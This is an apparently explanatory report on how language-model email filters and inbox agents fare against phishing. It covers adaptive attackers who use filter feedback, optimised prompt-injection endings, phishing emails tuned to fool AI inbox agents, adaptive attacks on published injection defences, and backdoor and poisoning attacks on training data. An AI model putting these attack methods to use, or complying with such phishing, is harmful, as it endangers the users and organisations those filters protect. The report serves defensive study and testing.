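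Nine of the ten detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on machine-written text than on human-written text, although the two sets of emails also differed in other ways. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written text, dropped from 0.78 on that text to 0.53 on machine-written text, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Its score also varied with the rewriting procedure, from 0.74 on emails from one to 0.46 on emails from another.

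Nobody can measure the distance directly for all email, but any filter's results give a minimum for the emails in the test. GPT-4 caught 365 of Afane and colleagues' 400 phishing emails reworded with examples, or 91%, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The distance in that sample was therefore at least about 0.9, so the two types of mail were still largely distinguishable after one round of rewording. But the choice of legitimate mail can inflate the distance. In the paper's other dataset, the legitimate emails came from online discussions and newsletters, which differ from phishing in subject as well as style. Fake invoices would probably be much closer to real invoices than to newsletters.

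*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) shows what happens when the measurable difference between malicious and ordinary text disappears. The study measured the chance that a classifier scores a random bot above a random person, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used the content of posts scored 0.842. Realistic rewriting lowered this by only 0.06, but replacing the content measurements with values drawn from human accounts lowered it to 0.466. A classifier that used account behaviour stayed at 0.981. Email filters can similarly use sender history and link destinations, because the limit on detection depends on what the filter can observe.

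### Judging the request instead of the style

A defender might reply that rewording a malicious message doesn't change its purpose. The message still has to get a click, a payment or a secret from the recipient, and a filter can judge that request however politely the attacker words it.

Suppose every malicious message contains a certain type of request, and a share $s$ of legitimate messages also contains one. A filter that flags every message with such a request has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of $s$, so the total variation distance between the distributions of malicious and legitimate messages is at least $1 - s$, however the attacker words the request. For example, if every malicious message asks the recipient to sign in through a link, and 5% of legitimate messages do too, the distance is at least 0.95.

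A filter that flagged every request to sign in would have a precision of about 2% if 1 message in 1,000 were malicious. To be usable, it has to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The text of the two may differ only slightly, and rewording can make the difference smaller.

Language models can usually identify the request in an email. Toth and colleagues asked five models whether the sender of each of 99 emails wanted the recipient to follow a link, open an attachment, or reply, or whether the request was unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer in all five runs for 98% of the emails, GPT-5.2 for 88%, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B for 62%. The emails weren't written to disguise the request, and recognizing that a sender wants the recipient to follow a link doesn't establish that doing so is harmful.

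Attackers can also make the request less explicit. Chen and colleagues compared machine-written phishing that two detectors caught with machine-written phishing that only one of them, SecureNet, caught. In the messages that the other detector missed, urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common, and requests to log in or submit information were 17 to 34 points less common. Conversational wording was about equally common in both groups. These are correlations, but they suggest that a softer request helps the attacker more than a friendlier tone does.

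**A message that only opens a conversation.** An attacker may begin by using a colleague's name and asking whether the recipient is free to help with something. The message contains no link and asks only for a reply, not for money or a secret. Many real colleagues write the same thing, so a filter that flagged it would be unusable. The harmful request comes after the recipient has answered. The argument that an attack must contain its harmful request therefore applies to the whole conversation but not to each message in it. A filter could judge each new message together with the earlier ones, which would help if the attacker asks for gift cards in the third email, but not if the conversation has moved to the telephone by then.

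A fake routine invoice explicitly requests payment, but so does a real one. If the attacker copies a real supplier's layout and wording, the bank account may be the only difference, and a filter that has only the text can't tell which account is right. The request is a more useful signal when the message announces a change of bank details, since suppliers rarely do that. Even then, some announcements are genuine, and rewording can make a false one match them. An organisation can avoid relying on the filter by confirming every change of bank details through a telephone number it already has on file.

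## Attackers who learn from the filter's answers

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote a message once and never found out what happened to it. An attacker who gets feedback, meaning any information about how the filter treated a message, can revise the message and try again. An adaptive attacker, who designs or revises messages in response to a particular defence, can do much more with feedback.

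### Where an email attacker gets feedback

| Feedback | What the attacker learns | Where an email attacker can get it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | One mailing to strangers who don't respond |
| Delivered or not | Whether the message got through | A test mailbox at the same provider, a bounce, a click or a reply |
| Label | How the filter classified the message | The same product, bought or rented, with the administrator's view |
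| Score | How close the message came to a different verdict | A product or model service that returns probabilities |

The most dependable way for attackers to learn whether a message gets through is to send it to a test mailbox, which they can open with a free provider. The phishing kit that Varonis analysed in 2026 automates this check. The result may differ for the victim's mailbox, though, because filters often take the recipient's contacts and the organisation's settings into account.

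Other signals are harder to interpret. If a server refuses a message during delivery, the sender gets an error code, but a filter that accepts the message and then quarantines it sends nothing back. A click suggests the message arrived, although security scanners also open links automatically. Silence could mean the filter blocked the message or the recipient ignored it.

An attacker can also buy access to the filter or to the model behind it. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for Jev, which returns a probability for each allowed answer, because it costs about four cents per million input tokens. Even if a filter's operator hides Jev's probabilities from senders, an attacker with an account can send Jev a similar question and read the probabilities it returns.

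Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels because they show partial progress. Suppose a filter flags messages with a phishing probability of 0.5 or more, and a change of wording lowers one message from 0.95 to 0.80. An attacker who receives only labels may discard the change because the message is still flagged, while one who receives scores keeps it and looks for another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that their own attack program's search would become essentially random if it received only success or failure.

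An attacker who can't see the filter's scores can still roughly compare two styles of message by sending several in each and counting how many arrive. If 3 of 10 arrive in one style and 1 of 10 in the other, the attacker has weak evidence that the first is the better one to develop. This method takes many more messages than reading a score.

### What repetition achieves

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

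$$1-(1-p)^n$$

GPT-4o missed about 4% of Hasan and colleagues' reworded emails. That rate is much less reassuring if each attacker can send 50 messages instead of one. With a 4% chance per attempt, the probability that at least one message gets through passes 50% at the 17th attempt and reaches $1-0.96^{50}$, or about 87%, after 50.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Some malicious messages are harder to disguise than others. Suppose half of them have an 8% chance of passing the filter on every attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 4%, but only 49% of messages get through within 50 attempts. If a filter always gives the same text the same verdict, resending it unchanged achieves nothing. Failed attempts can also alert the provider, which may block the sender before the fiftieth attempt.

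Attackers can become more successful by reusing strategies that worked before. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents write injections against other models in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the first 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attackers couldn't reuse successful strategies from earlier scenarios, but in only 5% when they could. A designer who calculates the risk of repeated attacks from the success rate of first attempts would miss this improvement.

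### A search guided by probabilities

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) compared fixed attacks on Jev with attacks that used its answers. The question put to Jev was whether an email mentioned a machine learning course. The attacker could change only the email, which Jev received in a separate field from the question.

The researchers tried fixed prompt injections, including direct commands, forged answers and fake markers for the end of the email. None changed a correct answer from Jev in 10,240 paired comparisons between clean and injected emails. These tests alone would have made Jev look immune.

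They then added a short ending to each email and used a program to improve it. The program repeatedly made small random changes, queried Jev with each version, and kept the versions that most raised the probability of the wrong answer. The endings could not contain words about the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. Of 28 searches, 11 succeeded, after a median of 1,287 queries. The searches covered only nine emails, and at least one search succeeded on seven of them. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost roughly ten cents.

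A smaller comparison, on three emails, indicates how much the feedback mattered. Random changes made without feedback never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%, while two methods that used feedback each changed the answer on one of the three emails. The researchers also used what they learned from earlier searches. After the first 16 produced five successes, they wrote new starting texts that resembled what those searches had converged on, and the next 12 produced six. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement, but they are a reason not to treat the 28 searches as independent trials.

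The program could also look for one ending that worked on many emails. An ending developed on ten emails changed Jev's answer on 14 of 30 others (47%, 95% confidence interval about 28% to 66%) without any further queries. An attacker could therefore do all the testing in private and send the victim's filter only the finished message.

This test measured reading comprehension, not phishing detection. Its question had a clear answer, whereas a phishing verdict depends on several signals, so the 39% success rate isn't an estimate for a phishing filter. The zero success rate for fixed injections doesn't apply to phishing filters either, since Li and colleagues got some phishing past Jev with forged verdicts. Their adaptive search also succeeded on 5 of 50 harmful requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that models that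 write text have the weakness too.

The searches targeted a yes-or-no version of the question, but each request also included a version in which Jev chose between named options. When the researchers rechecked the 11 successful endings, the yes-or-no answer was wrong in 31 of 33 queries and the choice answer in only 1. Adding a warning to treat the email as untrusted text helped much less, since the yes-or-no answer was still wrong in 23 of 33. Designers could have the filter ask for a verdict in both forms and send disagreements to review. However, a search aimed at the choice version also found working endings, so an attacker who could see both scores could probably optimise against both.

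### Phishing emails optimised on an agent's behaviour

*FlipJev*'s endings often looked odd, so a recipient might notice them. Tan and colleagues instead optimised whole phishing emails, which had to look realistic, in their AgentPhishing benchmark. The targets were language models acting as inbox assistants, which could report an email, archive it, reply, click a link or provide information.

The program PhishOpt keeps a set of instructions for writing phishing emails. One language model writes a batch of emails from the instructions, and the target agent handles them. Another model then proposes an edit to the instructions, which PhishOpt keeps only if the agent does worse on a new batch. A realism check excludes commands to the agent's model and fake system messages, so the emails have to rely on persuasion. PhishOpt's feedback is a summary of the agent's chosen actions and draft replies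 over each batch, without the agent's probabilities.

All six agents caught every phishing email from old public collections and complied with none. The table shows the results on emails written with the original instructions and with the optimised ones.

| Agent | Caught, original instructions | Caught, optimised instructions | Complied, optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
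| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The old emails therefore did not reveal the differences between agents. Some of the collections date from 2005 to 2008, and those emails may well have been in the models' training data.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both resisted emails optimised on themselves. Claude also caught every email optimised on the other agents, but Gemini caught only 64% of those optimised on Qwen. An attacker who makes no progress against one agent may therefore do better by optimising emails on a weaker one.

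Tan and colleagues also turned what had worked into a general set of instructions and tried it on nine more agents. Four of them, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max, each caught at most 1 of 11 phishing emails and complied with 5 to 10. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each caught at least 10. Most of the weak agents were small or inexpensive models, but Claude Haiku 4.5, also a small model, caught all 11.

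Each of these rates comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails. A model that catches 12 of 12 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 22%. The drops in the table may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the published rates match the most successful of up to 25 rounds, and which round is most successful depends partly on luck. This bias doesn't affect the results for the nine further agents, since PhishOpt never optimised against them.

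"Caught" is also unusually broad here, covering any email that the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from. An agent that archived everything would therefore score 100%. The published precision figures imply that GPT-5.6 did one of these things with 8 of the 9 harmless emails in the general test, and Claude Opus 4.8 with all 9. Explicit reports are closer to a filter's verdict. GPT-5.6 reported all 11 phishing emails but also 5 of the 9 harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported all 11 and only 1 harmless one.

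### Continuing a task instead of creating urgency

The optimised emails often presented a request as the next step in work already under way, such as a software migration that the recipient had supposedly discussed with the sender. Tan and colleagues scored 180 phishing emails for six persuasion techniques and compared the scores with the agents' mistakes. Agents were more likely to miss emails that appealed to an existing commitment (correlation 0.24) and less likely to miss those that pressed for a quick response (−0.20).

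These correlations are weak and don't prove that the framing caused the misses, but a further experiment supports that explanation. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of emails written with the general instructions, 58% when the researchers removed the appeals to an existing commitment, and 100% when they used appeals to authority and urgency instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 67%, 92% and 100%, respectively.

Models have good reason to treat urgency as suspicious, since it appears throughout old phishing collections and filter prompts often list it. A request that continues an earlier task resembles ordinary office mail. The task also gives the recipient a reason for the request, and a filter that sees only one message can't check whether the earlier conversation took place. A filter with mailbox access could look for that conversation and treat its absence as a warning. This would work against a stranger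 who invents a thread, but not against someone who has taken over an account with real ones.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

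The table shows some of the results for prompt injection against AI agents. The fixed attack used one standard template. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the injection based on earlier results, with up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
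| Delimiters (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Second run for comparison (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed against all eight configurations, including the one with no defence. That test would have given a designer no basis for choosing among them, although adaptive attacks had success rates ranging from 47% to 81%. Successful attacks took a median of 38 to 110 queries, depending on the defence. Some defences also reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the share of these tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

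The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Only 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini with three of the defences succeeded at both the attacker's task and the user's. Yet in each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated attack, at least one participant got the agent to carry out the attacker's task. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A low success rate per attempt is therefore a poor predictor of whether a large group of persistent attackers will eventually get through.

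These results don't translate directly into attack success rates for email filters. Most of the tests required an agent to take a specific action, which is harder for an attacker than getting one of two labels. But contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and few email attackers get that much feedback. Nasr and colleagues also gave attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. That effort matters to a filter operator too, because a phisher who has to spend a week on each successful message will send fewer of them.

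Later studies support the main finding, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested several defences on one small model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked the model's answers for secrets stopped all 15,000 attacks on it. Such a check can't protect an email filter's verdict, because "safe" is also the correct answer for harmless email.

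Models have improved since Nasr and colleagues' tests. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed injections no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025, and recent Gemini models fail against fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest. But attacking agents running on Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. None of the three weaker Gemini models succeeded against it within 150 queries. An unchanged defence can therefore pass an adaptive test one year and fail the next because attackers have a better model.

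Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's additional defences for those tests. In a separate test with the defences on, another version of their attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries. The defences may account for some of the lower rate, but the test also used a different attacker, different cases and far fewer queries.

Testing a defence only on fixed attacks shows whether it stops attackers who copy those texts and get no feedback. The result can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often an attacker with a test mailbox would succeed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, defences with a 0% attack success rate on fixed attacks had rates from 47% to 89% on adaptive ones. An adaptive test should specify what feedback the attacker received, how many attempts were allowed and which model wrote the attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection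 in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that tests of agent defences also record how much useful work the agent still completes and how often it asks a person for approval. For a filter, the equivalents are the false positive rate and the number of messages sent for review.

### Limiting what attackers can learn

An operator can hide scores, limit the number of attempts or delay verdicts. Each of these can make the underlying weakness harder to find, but none removes it.

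Hiding the filter's scores would probably have stopped *FlipJev* in the form tested, because its search relied entirely on probabilities and random changes made without them failed. It wouldn't have stopped PhishOpt, which needed only the agent's actions. Hiding explanations seems to help less. When Kurakin and colleagues hid the target model's reasoning from a mid-strength attacker, the share of scenarios in which the model resisted the attack rose from 61% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 68% to 70% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Hiding scores and explanations also hurts legitimate customers, because administrators use them to correct mistakes.

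A rate limit of 100 test messages a day per account would lengthen the median successful search in *FlipJev* from a minute or two to 13 days. The search for an ending that works on many emails could test up to 5,000 candidates on ten emails each. Those 50,000 queries would take 500 days with one account, or ten days with 50 accounts. The limit would barely affect the attacks on GPT-5 Mini, most of which needed about 100 queries or fewer. A simple cap could also block legitimate email, since a busy mailbox can receive hundreds of messages a day. A provider could instead look for mailboxes that receive many slightly different versions of one message, which is rare in ordinary use.

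Delaying the filter's verdicts works best against attacks that need many rounds of queries. *FlipJev*'s program tested 64 new endings per round, so 1,287 queries would take about 20 rounds. If each round took a day, the search would take almost three weeks. The attacker could compensate by testing more versions per round, though a rate limit would make that harder. Few organisations would accept a day's delay on all mail, so an operator might hold only suspicious messages. Delivering a message first and removing it later avoids the delay for legitimate senders, but gives the victim time to click.

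These limits apply only to feedback that the operator controls. An attacker who rents the same product under another name can test messages there and send only the finished one to the victim, whose filter never receives the failed attempts. The vendor can more easily catch this, for example by checking whether a new customer's mail consists mostly of variations on a single message.

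## Attackers who know the filter or influence its training

An attacker with a test mailbox learns about a filter by testing one message at a time. An attacker who knows how the filter classifies messages can skip much of that testing, and one who can influence its training may be able to change its decisions. Many defences are designed for attackers who have neither this knowledge nor this influence.

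### Four levels of knowledge

| The attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | Send text that has worked on other filters |
| The model family | Test drafts on the same model with a guessed prompt |
| The prompt | Use the filter's exact labels and meet any condition that the prompt treats as a sign of safety |
| The weights | Calculate how each token moves the verdict and optimise the text directly |

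If a filter runs on an unmodified open model, anyone can download the weights, so an attacker may have them before learning the prompt, which may be the only secret. A prompt can leak through an employee, a customer who is allowed to edit it, or a written explanation that repeats part of it.

### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. For a filter, this means testing each defence against an attacker who knows the model, the prompt and the rules. But a filter has almost nothing that works like a key. A leaked prompt is harder to replace than a stolen key, which an operator can swap for another random one. Any prompt has to describe phishing, so attackers can guess much of it, and a new version will resemble the old one. Theedge markers that some filters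 generate at random and put around each message are the closest thing to a key, but they only protect against an attacker faking where the message starts or ends.

Secrecy slows attackers down, which is why the email security vendor Proofpoint (2026) keeps its training method private. The delay is useful if the operator changes the filter before attackers work out how it operates, but secrecy also prevents customers from checking the method. An operator can keep the filter's prompt secret and still measure the miss rate as if attackers had read it.

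Knowledge of a filter is more useful to an attacker when many users share that filter. Wittel and Wu noted in 2004 that a spammer with an account inside an organisation could study its filter, and that a single shared configuration was easier to attack than filters trained for each user. A vendor that runs one prompt for all its customers has the same problem.

### Proof Pudding

In 2019, researchers copied part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter using the spam scores it wrote into a header of each message. Senders wouldn't normally see this header, but if they wrote to a mailbox that didn't exist, a server behind the filter could bounce the message back with the header still attached.

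In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the scored emails they had collected and the code for training a copycat model on them. An attacker could use the copy to find wording that scored well without contacting the real filter, and then send only the finished message. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, describes the goal as delivering malicious emails. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classifies the case, known as Proof Pudding, as a research exercise in which the emails got past the live system.

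Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw low severity, 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the product didn't use the copied score directly to block spam, its spam rules changed every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that scored mail separately for each recipient. These points limit what an attacker could gain from the copy, but they don't contradict the finding that the researchers could build one. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid recipients at the filter, which prevents the bounces, and said they could also remove the header.

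A similar leak from a language-model filter might reveal more, because it could include a written explanation as well as a probability. The attacker would learn from the explanation what to change, although the search in *FlipJev* needed only the probability. A language-model filter would probably be harder to copy faithfully. The 2019 product gave each word a numerical score, so a copy could be fairly accurate by estimating those scores. A language model's verdict depends on how the words combine, and a small model trained on leaked scores might match it on ordinary mail but not on the unusual messages an attacker wants to try. An attacker who knows the model family could instead rent the same model and guess the prompt. Operators should strip scores and explanations from everything that leaves the organisation, including bounces and automatic replies.

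### Attacks that carry over to another model

Practising on a copy of the filter or a substitute helps an attacker only if the attack also works on the real filter. Researchers call this transfer, and success rates vary widely.

Text that a program has fitted closely to one model often fails on another. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), injections optimised with full access to a model's internals succeeded 58.6% of the time on that model but only 5.55% on Llama 3.1. The success rate of the paper's own method, designed to find text that depends less on one model, fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. Handwritten injections never worked on GPT-4o-mini, possibly because its developer had trained it to resist familiar ones.

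Attacks seem to transfer better between models with similar training. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts developed on Qwen2.5-Max succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek R1, but only 40% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini in the same test. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that prompts that make a model reason at enormous length transferred poorly even within one model family, but well between models fine-tuned on the same data. An attacker may therefore learn less from knowing a filter's model family than from knowing its training data.

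Some very simple attacks developed on one model also work on many others. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a small open model to find phrases of about four words that raised the score of any text. The same phrases made Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 give top scores. Those models are now old, but in the 2026 AgentPhishing tests, phishing emails optimised on one agent also got past some of the others.

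*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks built from a model's internal numerical representations almost never transferred to other models, while attacks written as text can. The first result gives email filters little protection, because email attackers can only send text. Nobody can yet reliably predict which texts will transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes transfer as well established but says that researchers lack a detailed understanding of when and why it happens.

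Most of these experiments measured jailbreaks or runaway reasoning rather than phishing classification, so their percentages don't predict how often an email would get past a filter. Even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker who has many texts to try. Switching to a model from another developer may stop attacks prepared for the old one, but the operator would have to test the new model from scratch.

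### What the wording of the prompt changes

Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (March 2026) measured how much a filter's verdicts depend on its instructions. The study gave 11 models 2,000 emails under each of 10 prompts, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Half the emails were phishing, with text that Gemini 3 Flash wrote around real malicious links. Each tested model had to decide whether to follow each link or block it.

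GPT-4o-mini missed 97% of the phishing under one prompt and less than 1% under another. The prompt that produced the 97% is quite ordinary, although Litvak at one point calls the prompts behind such failures adversarially optimised. The prompt makes the model an assistant to a busy executive and discourages "excessive verification" of normal business messages. A company could easily write something similar for an inbox assistant. The other prompt told the model to put security first, and the published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini then also blocked about 83% of legitimate mail.

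Litvak also wrote a prompt with a more specific rule, to judge an email mainly by whether the sender's domain matches the domain in the link. This worked well on ordinary phishing, where the two usually differ. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both. The test set included 73 phishing emails of this kind. The table shows averages across the 11 models.

| Prompt | Caught, ordinary phishing | Caught, matching domains | Legitimate mail blocked |
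|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 54.9% | 81.2% | 23% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% | 57% |
| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% | about 8% |

When the prompt didn't mention domains, the models caught more of the emails with matching domains than of ordinary phishing, so those emails weren't simply harder to recognise. The rule gave attackers a way past the filter. GPT-4o-mini fell the most, from 98.7% to 30.1%. When models gave more than a brief explanation for a wrong verdict, they usually cited the matching domains or the absence of warning signs, and some mentioned an odd link but gave more weight to the match.

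The 8% false positive rate is also too low. In the test set, 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, but real colleagues often share links to document or meeting services. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of 100 additional legitimate emails that linked to other domains. If such emails made up a fifth of an organisation's legitimate mail, its overall false positive rate would be roughly 17%, compared with 3.8% in the main test.

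Litvak argues that narrow instructions can make capable models worse, and gives Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example. It caught an average of 94.6% of phishing under six general prompts, but only 75.4% with the domain rule. However, the rule also reduced the share of legitimate mail the model blocked from 81% to less than 3%, so most operators would consider the change a large improvement.

Another prompt kept the rule but let the model block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the matching-domain phishing and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail with the same prompt, so a prompt tuned on one model may be unusable on another.

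To look for a limit to what prompts can do, Litvak reran three models with this last prompt on ten emails that all three had missed with it before. The models missed nine, nine and seven of the ten. This is weak evidence of a limit, because Litvak chose only emails that those models had already missed. The explanation offered for the misses is more convincing. A model that sees only the email can't look up how old a domain is, and GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established".

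The study didn't include an attacker who had obtained a prompt and written emails to suit it. Its results indicate that knowing the prompt could be valuable, and the domain rule is simple enough to guess. Operators should test each rule in a prompt with phishing emails that satisfy it.

An attacker who can edit a filter's prompt can directly change how it judges emails. Al Masoud and colleagues describe small changes to a language-model judge's written criteria that reduced its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while it still performed acceptably on the usual validation test. A filter's prompt therefore needs the same access controls and review as its code.

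### Poisoned training mail

If a filter learns from incoming mail, outsiders have some influence over how it classifies later messages. In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies training examples that make the filter learn the wrong thing. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists poisoning as one of three main types of attack on classifiers. The form Bursztein reported seeing most often was model skewing, in which attackers try to pollute the training data.

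Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how little poisoned mail an early filter could tolerate. They attacked SpamBayes, which gave each word a score based on the share $s$ of spam and the share $h$ of legitimate mail that contained it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s+h}$$

An attacker sends spam packed with ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. If a word appears in 2 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones, its spam score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word, the score rises to 0.83.

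In one experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. This is an attack on the filter's availability, because it blocks legitimate mail until the user gives up on the filter. However, each attack email contained up to about 90,000 different words, so a simple size limit would have excluded it.

A more selective version of the attack targeted one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails containing words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 target messages.

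Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that causes too many errors. It caught every untargeted attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't identify the targeted attack emails, because they do harm only when the message they target arrives. Gautham Koorma, in an article republished by 150sec, adds that training an extra model for every incoming email would cost too much at scale.

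### How few documents can affect a language model

Recent experiments suggest that a few bad examples can affect a model even when its training set is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish.

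The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

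An attacker could in principle use the same method to make a filter label any message containing a certain phrase as safe. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't know whether backdoors from initial training would survive the safety training that follows. More training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. Fine-tuning is a more plausible way to attack an email filter, because the attacker can email examples directly to the system that collects the training data. Al Masoud and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of a language-model judge's training data roughly tripled the scores the judge gave to the attacker's texts.

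### False reports, allow lists and remembered verdicts

An attacker could poison a filter that learns from user reports by opening many accounts with the email provider, sending phishing to them and marking it as legitimate. If every message contained the same unusual phrase, the filter could learn to accept phishing that contains it, giving the attacker a backdoor. The provider can reduce this risk by giving less weight to reports from new accounts, limiting the influence of any one group of accounts, and having analysts check reports before training on them.

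Proofpoint says its analysts review verdicts before they are used for retraining, and that a new model runs alongside the old one on live mail until staff approve it. Running the two models together should reveal a general rise in errors but would probably miss a backdoor, since ordinary mail doesn't contain the trigger.

An attacker can poison an allow list, which exempts certain senders from some checks, without influencing the model's training. The attacker could send harmless newsletters from a new domain until enough recipients approve it, and then send phishing. This works because approval is based on a sender's past behaviour, which may not predict the next message. Making entries expire and still checking links from approved senders would limit the damage.

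A filter may also store its past verdicts and add those on similar emails to the prompt as examples. One phishing email wrongly marked safe could then make the filter more likely to accept similar ones, even though the model's weights never change. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a related attack in which poisoned examples in a prompt made a model write faulty programs more than 80% of the time when a trigger was present. No comparable figure exists for email. An operator could store only verdicts that a person has confirmed, and delete any that turn out to be wrong.

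| Type of filter | What earlier mail can change |
|---|---|
| Fixed model and prompt, no memory | Nothing |
| Fixed model with an allow list that users can extend | Which senders skip checks |
| Fixed model that retrieves past verdicts | The examples in the prompt |
| Small model trained on a language model's tags | The small model's weights |
| Model retrained on user reports | The model's weights |

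A filter with a fixed model and prompt is safe from poisoned reports because it doesn't learn from them. However, the model's developer may have trained it on poisoned web pages, and the operator may loosen the prompt after many complaints, some of which could come from attackers. Any attack that works on a fixed filter also keeps working until someone changes the filter, whereas retraining can repair a weakness. An operator who wants both stability and repair can collect reports continuously, retrain only on a checked sample, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse.

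## When the filter cannot verify the sender

Some messages are harmless from one sender and fraudulent from another. A filter can't judge these reliably from the text, even if no attacker has studied its prompt or poisoned its training. Hasan and colleagues assume that the filter has no outside check on who sent a message, so any filter that fits their threat model has this problem.

### Two identical requests

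Suppose a company receives two identically worded emails that both carry a supplier's name. Each says that the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to reply for the new account details. The supplier wrote one, and an impostor wrote the other. Even if the emails had included account numbers, which would differ, the filter could not determine which account belonged to the supplier.

Let $x$ be the text and $V(x)$ the probability that a text-only filter flags it. Both emails have the same $x$, so

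$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{supplier}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{impostor}) = V(x)$$

For this pair, the filter's recall equals its false positive rate. A better model or a longer prompt can change $V(x)$, but only by the same amount for both emails. This is the extreme case of the limit on text classifiers, where the total variation distance is zero.

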